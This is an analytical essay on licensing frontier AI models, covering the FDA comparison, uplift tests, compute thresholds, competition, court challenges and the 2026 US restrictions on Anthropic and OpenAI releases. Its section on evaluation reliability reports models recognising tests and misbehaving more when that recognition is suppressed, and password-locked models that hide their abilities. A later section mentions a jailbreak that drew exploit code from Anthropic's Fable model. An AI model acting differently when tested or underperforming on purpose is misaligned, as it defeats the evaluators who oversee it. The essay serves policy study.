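*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with drugs in detail. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has also written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell think that simply copying the FDA's system would work badly for frontier AI.

An AI product is harder to define than a drug. A drug has a fixed formula, and a company cannot amend its application to cover a different drug. An AI developer can change a model's behavior after testing by fine-tuning it, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to the internet. A licensing law would have to specify which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

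Carpenter and Ezell also point to what economists call Knightian uncertainty about the harms, meaning that nobody can put reliable odds on the possible outcomes. The FDA can often estimate the chance that a drug will damage the heart, because it has decades of data on similar drugs. *Certified Safe* gives a more exact example from commercial space launches, where expected casualties from certain hazards may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody has the data to calculate such a number for a frontier model.

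Risks from AI may also spread beyond the original model and its users. A drug's side effects mostly harm the people who take it, so researchers can count them in a trial. A flaw in an AI model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and possibly to new models trained on its answers. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model's help may never have used it, so a trial that followed only users would miss them.

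Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product for a hospital or a bank. A single applicant answers for a whole drug application, but when an AI product fails, each company could reasonably argue that another one caused the problem.

Lawmakers could deal with much of the trouble over defining the product and assigning responsibility by drafting the law carefully. They could, for instance, limit approval to a stated configuration of a model and require anyone who alters it to reapply. Better drafting would not help with the lack of data on harms or with harm to people outside the trial.

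The AI Now Institute would avoid part of this problem by applying FDA-style approval to applications rather than to general-purpose models. Officials can test a program that reads medical scans by counting the tumors it finds and misses, and the FDA already approves AI-enabled medical devices. The institute thinks financial regulators' methods for handling risks to the whole system may be more useful for the underlying models, whose possible harms nobody can fully list in advance.

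The institute also notes that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its dangers, whereas AI policy has concentrated on safety. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because untreated cancer is worse. An AI regulator that measured only risk would have no basis for approving a useful but risky system in the same way.

### The AI equivalent of a clinical endpoint

An uplift study is the closest thing to a clinical trial for dangerous abilities. Researchers give one group of people access to a model, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on tasks such as those involved in making a biological weapon. OpenAI reported such a study in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The groups with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. We can infer little from that result about today's much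 stronger models, though the method still works.

A regulator could turn a study like this into a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the study measures the share of beginners who complete a harmless set of laboratory steps, and 10 percent succeed without AI. To pass, the developer would have to show with 95 percent confidence that its model raises this share by less than five percentage points. If the model makes no difference, the developer needs about 445 people in each group, or nearly 900 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of passing. That is well within the normal range for a phase 3 drug trial.

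The test's weak point is the link between the laboratory steps and a real attack. The steps are a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Drug regulators also use surrogates. Cancer trials often measure how long the disease takes to get worse, because an effect on survival takes longer to show. Researchers can later compare those results with how long patients lived, but nobody can check an AI test against actual pandemics. Experts therefore have to judge whether five percentage points is a serious danger or a trivial one.

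Aircraft tests have firmer limits. An airliner's wing must withstand 150 percent of the greatest load engineers expect in service. In 2006 a test wing for the Airbus A380 broke at about 147 percent, and Airbus strengthened the design. The AI equivalent would be to have experts attack a model's safeguards and to fail the model if they broke through within, for example, 100 hours. But engineers can calculate the greatest load on a wing from physics and weather records, while attackers keep inventing new methods, so a model that resisted for 100 hours in March could fail within minutes in June.

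Nuclear engineers can also calculate the risk of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts to start it, and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. The same calculation could understate the risk for an AI developer that uses a filter to block dangerous requests and a model trained to refuse them, because a cleverly disguised request may get past both. If each fails on 1 dangerous request in 100, but the model also fails on half of those that get past the filter, the combined failure rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

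### Whether evaluations are reliable enough

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the actual test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

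A model's ability to recognize tests matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often, so its good behavior in the original tests was partly a response to being tested.

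Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen installed that software deliberately. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests without its developer intending it, though a dishonest developer could also design it to do so. *Certified Safe* describes experiments with "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. A regulator testing such a model without the password would see only the weaker performance.

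These problems weaken reassuring results much more than alarming ones, because a model can perform below its ability on a test but not above it. If testers get a working recipe for a nerve agent, the model can produce one, whether or not it detected the test. If they get nothing, the model may be unable to help, or the testers may not have found the right approach. Evaluations can therefore justify refusing a license more easily than granting one, which is a difficulty for a system that relies on developers to prove their models safe.

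Events in 2026 have not settled what should count as a passing result. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes an FDA-style system, criticizes the White House's process for evaluating models, whose standards it considers obscure and seemingly arbitrary. That year export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and a reported White House request delayed an OpenAI model. Cato complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Supporters of stricter rules also object to the lack of a clear standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, for example, starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous.

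Carpenter and Ezell still see some hope for approval. They expect regulators to learn by experimenting, watching how other kinds of AI regulation work, and using better evaluations as researchers develop them. The history of drug regulation gives this some support. The AI Now Institute notes that companies learned much more about how their drugs worked once they had to provide evidence before selling them.

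An AI regulator could begin with the parts of drug approval that need no exact measure of risk. It could agree on the tests in writing beforehand, as *Certified Safe* proposes. It could also approve a model's release in stages, perhaps to 1,000 vetted users and then to 100,000, with the power to stop at any point. Staged release would catch faults that appear in everyday use, but it would be much less likely to catch a rare catastrophic misuse, because the person who would attempt it might not be among the first 100,000 users.

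## Objections to licensing and the replies to them

### Enforcement as training gets cheaper

Licensing frontier models works only if the government can stop people from training them without a license. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023) that no government could do this for long. They write that a malicious developer can ignore the requirement, so officials would have to find illegal training runs by watching data centers. As training got cheaper, officials would have to watch smaller and smaller data centers, which would take harsher surveillance and much more help from other countries.

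At the time, Falcon was one of the best freely available language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price Narayanan and Kapoor found. They also noted that the cost of training a program to recognize images fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

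If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps halving at a steady rate, it follows this formula:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here C0 is the cost today, t is the time from now and h is the halving time. For language models, h seems to be much shorter than 15 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold each year. It gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold annual fall makes h equal to 12 ÷ log2(10), or about 3.6 months. The table applies these figures to a model that costs $100 million to train today, assuming the price of computation stays the same.

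| Yearly fall in computation | Halving time (h) | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | $50 million | $25 million | 6.6 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | $10 million | $1 million | 2 years |
| 50 times | 2.1 months | $2 million | $40,000 | 14 months |

If training the model cost $1 million, far more groups could do it than any agency could police. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would delay this by a few years at most, and the middle row of the table suggests about two.

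Estimates of h are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the computation needed falls sixfold each year, but their results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Small developers may benefit less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help more as training runs get bigger. But developers who follow the leaders can copy what already works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation these developers need falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

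Supporters of licensing can reply that a license need only cover the frontier, which keeps moving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest training run today takes 10^26 operations, the largest in two years would take 2.5 × 10^27 at that rate, while a model as good as today's best would need only 10^24. If the threshold rose with the frontier, only a few companies with enormous data centers would still need a license.

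A compute threshold for licensing works for dangers that appear first in the newest models, but only while those models are new. If today's best model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, in two years a model trained with 10^24 operations could do the same and fall below the threshold. The government would have had those two years to prepare, perhaps by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Licensing may therefore be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how much time it provides.

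To keep controlling the same level of danger for longer, a government would have to lower the threshold every year and look for smaller training runs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks this is still possible because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. One way to enforce that would be to track researchers and interview them regularly. This largely confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's view that lasting enforcement would require extraordinary powers.

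### What a compute threshold misses

A threshold of 10^26 operations counts only training computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a powerful model without crossing such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or have the model do more computation each time someone uses it.

The last method requires no extra training. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will produce at least one correct answer 99.4 percent of the time, and a user who can check the answers needs only one. Ansari suggests that with enough computation at run time, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24. The thresholds that Ansari reviewed, including the European Union's threshold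 of 10^25, do not count computation at run time.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. At that rate, a copy of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning usually takes under 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but adding 1 percent will rarely push a model over it.

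Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and say that the number was never meant to measure risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold as a first filter to identify models that officials should examine more closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without such a filter the rules would also fall on startups, which would help the large companies.

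An imprecise threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in a licensing law. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, a disclosure law makes the developer write an unnecessary report, while a licensing law may keep the model off the market for months. A licensing agency could shorten this delay by using the threshold only to decide which models to test, and then quickly approving those with no dangerous abilities. This would work only for a license to release a model, not for a license to train one, because a model can't be tested before it is trained.

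*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies rather than deciding which models to cover. A company spending billions on AI would then be covered however it divided its computation between training and use. This would close most of the gaps for large laboratories, but it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from the answers of a large company's model. Barnett argues that if a model needs a great deal of computation at run time to become dangerous, only large data centers may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those.

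### Who would judge the applications

An agency also needs grounds for refusing a license. Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency could write standards for a general-purpose model without knowing how people will use the model. The same model can give detailed answers about viruses in a research hospital, where they are valuable, and in an anonymous chat, where they are more worrying. Guha and colleagues also ask which part of the government would enforce the standards, and how it would keep licensing from spreading to more and more software.

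Guha and colleagues are also wary of regulating in a panic, and they see an uncanny resemblance between the alarm about AI and an earlier one about synthetic biology. In 2010, an advance in that field led to a congressional hearing and to warnings that amateurs would make biological weapons. One article imagined a virus aimed at the president's DNA. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics, and the predicted disasters did not happen. But the comparison shows only that such fears can be wrong, and frontier models have improved much faster than amateur biologists did.

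Governments have more expertise now than when Guha and colleagues wrote. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at cyberattack tasks than the best recent models.

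That result would not have settled a license application, because the testers compared Kimi K3 with other models, while a licensing agency would have to decide whether the model's abilities were acceptable. CAISI also could not enforce such a decision, because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets voluntary standards and has no regulatory powers. So the shortage of staff looks easier to fix than the lack of criteria.

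An agency could start with the limits in companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call these templates incomplete but ready to use. Using them would save years of drafting, but the largest developers would in effect be writing the rules for themselves and their competitors.

### Competition and regulatory capture

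Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Wheeler saw this at the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses once came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. In the Brookings essay, he recalls that the industry got these duties weakened or removed, kept its protection from competitors, and used the resulting wealth to gain political power.

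Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in AI. Licensed companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one security flaw could expose them all, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software might be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what hundreds of millions of people could discuss with a chatbot.

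The comparison with broadcasting is weaker in one respect. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one company means refusing another. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standards, as the Federal Aviation Administration can approve any number of aircraft designs. The danger is that established companies would find the standards easier to meet than new ones would.

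How much licensing would limit competition depends on who could enter the market without it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier developers in the United States. The cost of computing already keeps most others out. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Under most proposals, a startup that builds products on someone else's model would not need a license.

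Licensing would hit companies just below the frontier hardest. Suppose an application costs $20 million to prepare. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20 percent to a $100 million one, and the smaller company may have no older product to sell while it waits. With only three leaders, keeping out a fourth would matter a great deal. An agency with three main applicants would also depend on them for information, and its staff would have few other potential employers in the industry.

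Licensing could be hard to enforce and still protect the leading companies from competition. These objections seem to conflict, because licensing wouldn't protect those companies much if anyone could cheaply train a powerful model without a license. But businesses with customers and investors would obey the law even if criminals ignored it. Licensing would then keep out honest competitors without stopping the people it was meant to stop, and this becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

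Wheeler would avoid the problem by having a new agency set standards for everyone who offers AI, without granting licenses. The Federal Communications Commission already does this for devices that emit radio signals. Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet the commission's limits on interference, but the commission did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. This approach would spread the burden of AI regulation more evenly, but it would also require measurable limits on harm, which don't yet exist for the catastrophic risks that led people to propose licensing.

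### Open-weight models and foreign developers

In 2023 the best models came from a few American companies, so a US license could have covered nearly all of them. By late 2026 Chinese developers were close behind and releasing their weights for free. Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek held most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn report. Other developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone.

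Estimates of the gap depend on the test. The Hugging Face report puts the best open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI's measure put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building websites, but the British and American testers found it well behind on cyberattacks. The abilities that a license would be meant to control may therefore spread more slowly than the headline scores suggest, but they do spread. The British institute put the overall gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according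 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Congress can't require a laboratory in Beijing to get permission before training a model. It could bar American cloud companies from offering unlicensed models, which would keep most businesses from using them, but individuals would be much harder to stop. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. Wheeler compares such users to pirate radio stations. His agency finds those stations by tracing their signals, but someone running a model at home doesn't broadcast anything.

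A slow licensing system could also put American companies at a disadvantage. If approval took two months after training, as in the example of a 3 × 10^26 run, a US developer would usually still release its model before an open rival caught up. If it took a year, people could download an equally capable Chinese model long before the American one went on sale. Chinese models are already cheaper. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one web design test at less than a tenth of the price. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* adds that unpredictable US decisions about access to American models have pushed more customers toward Chinese ones.

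Supporters of licensing can partly answer this objection by arguing that followers may depend on the leaders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If Chinese developers rely on American models' answers, delaying an American release or requiring the company to detect and block mass copying would slow them down too. It is unclear by how much, because Chinese companies also have talented researchers and publish many of their own methods.

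Even a lag of a few months has some value, because a software company with early access to a new model can use it to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have anything as good. A license could make such a period of early access compulsory. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently would take an agreement with China that binds dozens of capable companies there.

### Legal challenges in the United States

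A company refused a license would probably sue. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation sound policy, find that its main risks in court come from the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the law governing federal agencies.

The first issue is whether an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a license to export his encryption program. The courts that heard the case protected the source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher think the algorithms used in training would get similar protection. They doubt that the weights would, because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody can read. A model's answers are probably protected as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

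If the First Amendment does apply, a license to release a model would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts allow licensing systems of this kind if they have four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a license;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with approval regulation, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Congress could require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, but make the agency defend any refusal in court. The government would then tend to lose when the evidence was inconclusive, as it often is with frontier models.

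The agency would not need these safeguards if a court found the rules content-neutral, meaning that they don't depend on the speech's message. Such rules need only be substantially related to an important government interest. A limit on a model's ability to copy itself to other computers might qualify as content-neutral. A test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen probably would not, because the testers judge the text of its answers. If it did not, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

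Few laws survive strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher see a helpful precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was planning an attack on the United States. Help with biological weapons is a similar danger. Some judges may find the risk that an AI system will escape human control too speculative. A statute would therefore be more likely to survive if it listed specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and did not cover political opinions or ordinary misinformation.

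The second group of challenges concerns who may issue licenses. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. No current agency has clear authority to license general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher point out that this law exists to secure supplies for national defense, and they think it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

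Congress could remove most of this risk by naming an agency and stating that it may stop a training run, a commercial release or the publication of weights. The agency's decisions would still have to be consistent and supported by evidence, because courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". Missing standards would therefore still be a problem, since an agency that could not explain why a given score was too dangerous might lose in court.

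The other difficulty is that rulemaking is slow. For a major new rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 180 days, and a final review up to 90 more. Together these steps take between seven months and a year, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer every comment. Open models may have caught up with the frontier by then. Congress can exempt the agency from White House review or set a shorter deadline. It can also waive public comment, but smaller companies and outside researchers would then lose one of their few chances to object to standards that the largest developers helped write.

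## How governments have controlled model releases in practice

In June 2026, the US government had no licensing law but kept the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the open market, one for nearly three weeks and the other for about two. It sent Anthropic an export-control letter and made a request to OpenAI. President Trump had recently signed an order disclaiming any mandatory license. China has required companies to file public AI services for review since 2023. In 2024, India told companies to get permission for untested models, but this instruction lasted only two weeks.

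### The executive order of June 2

The US episode began with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix their systems before criminals had anything similar. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials then publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Trump shelved a draft order in May. Lobbying reportedly cut the review period in the order from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

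The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text that Trump signed on June 2. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers and to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use that process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with officials.

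The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore creates no new power to license models, but it does not stop agencies from using their existing powers, which a later clause preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

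### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market research group.

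The U.S. Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to control access to an AI model. Such a letter privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

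The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

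Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

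On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. A licensing agency might have set much the same conditions, but Anthropic agreed to these in talks while its main product was offline.

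### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

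OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26 it instead began a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI's tests had put the model below the "critical" level in its safety policy. The model had found flaws in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. The government was therefore more cautious than the company's written threshold required, though OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds could not capture every danger.

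CAISI, the federal testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish the final version. Officials showed it to companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely largely on memory.

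Most of what the public knows comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

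GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its critical level for cyberattacks, went through a government review before its release. OpenAI began offering it on September 3, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. In an interview with Axios, Sam Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

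Six days later, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret, but not the standards and structure of the process. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord, which added voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits but did not make the review law.

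### Licensing in all but name

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) made that argument on June 29, while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues at greater length that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access, and when the public gets access. After what happened to Anthropic, every developer would know the possible consequences of refusing a request.

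The White House rejects this description. An official objected even to the phrase "green light" for GPT-5.6, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The official cited the disclaimer in the June order.

The denial is wrong in Anthropic's case, because the Commerce letter required a license. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the export rule took the product off the US market too.

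The denial is formally correct for OpenAI, since the government asked, rather than ordered, the company to limit the release. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had shut down its closest rival's best models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Fear of those tools may not fully explain OpenAI's decision, because it had already been working with officials on the release before the order to Anthropic.

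The government had acquired much of a licensing agency's power to stop releases, but without the rest of a licensing system. Under approval regulation, a developer cannot release a model until it has proved its case, whereas Anthropic released Fable lawfully and lost it three days later. Companies also had no application to complete and no certificate to protect them afterwards. The result was closer to an informal veto, which officials could use before or after a launch.

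### Comparison with a statutory license

*Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator agree on requirements and tests in advance. But under the Trump AI framework in 2026, the threshold for coverage was classified and the definitions were vague. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

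Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but they could publish which abilities they test for and what level triggers a restriction.

There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and the dispute over Fable had centered on that question. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. A finding like Amazon's would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could adopt such a scale quickly, but companies would then have written the standard that applies to them.

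Both informal restrictions ended within three weeks, sooner than most proposed licensing reviews would finish, but neither had an end date when it began, so customers could not plan around it. The later framework has a 30-day limit, but under the order this covers only the time before a model goes to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

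A licensing agency would normally have to explain a refusal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Bove (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could learn little from this about what to avoid. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that Commerce state publicly the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

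The weakest part of these controls was the process for appealing them. By its own terms, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the Commerce letter, exempts export decisions from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A company called Legion Legaltech sued anyway on June 23.

The directive raised a serious legal question about whether letting foreigners use a model counts as an export. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that users can copy much of a model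 through distillation. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted existing law covered it. Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but complied and negotiated. Its best models were offline, so it had good reason not to wait for a court.

The government also treated rivals differently, giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence that officials were worried about a class of models and not only about one company. But nobody can tell how much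 the dispute with Anthropic mattered, because the government had published no criteria for comparing the two decisions. Smaller developers complained that the framework was unclear. In August, Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

Much of the criticism was about how the government used its power over model releases, and several critics would write a version of that power into law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

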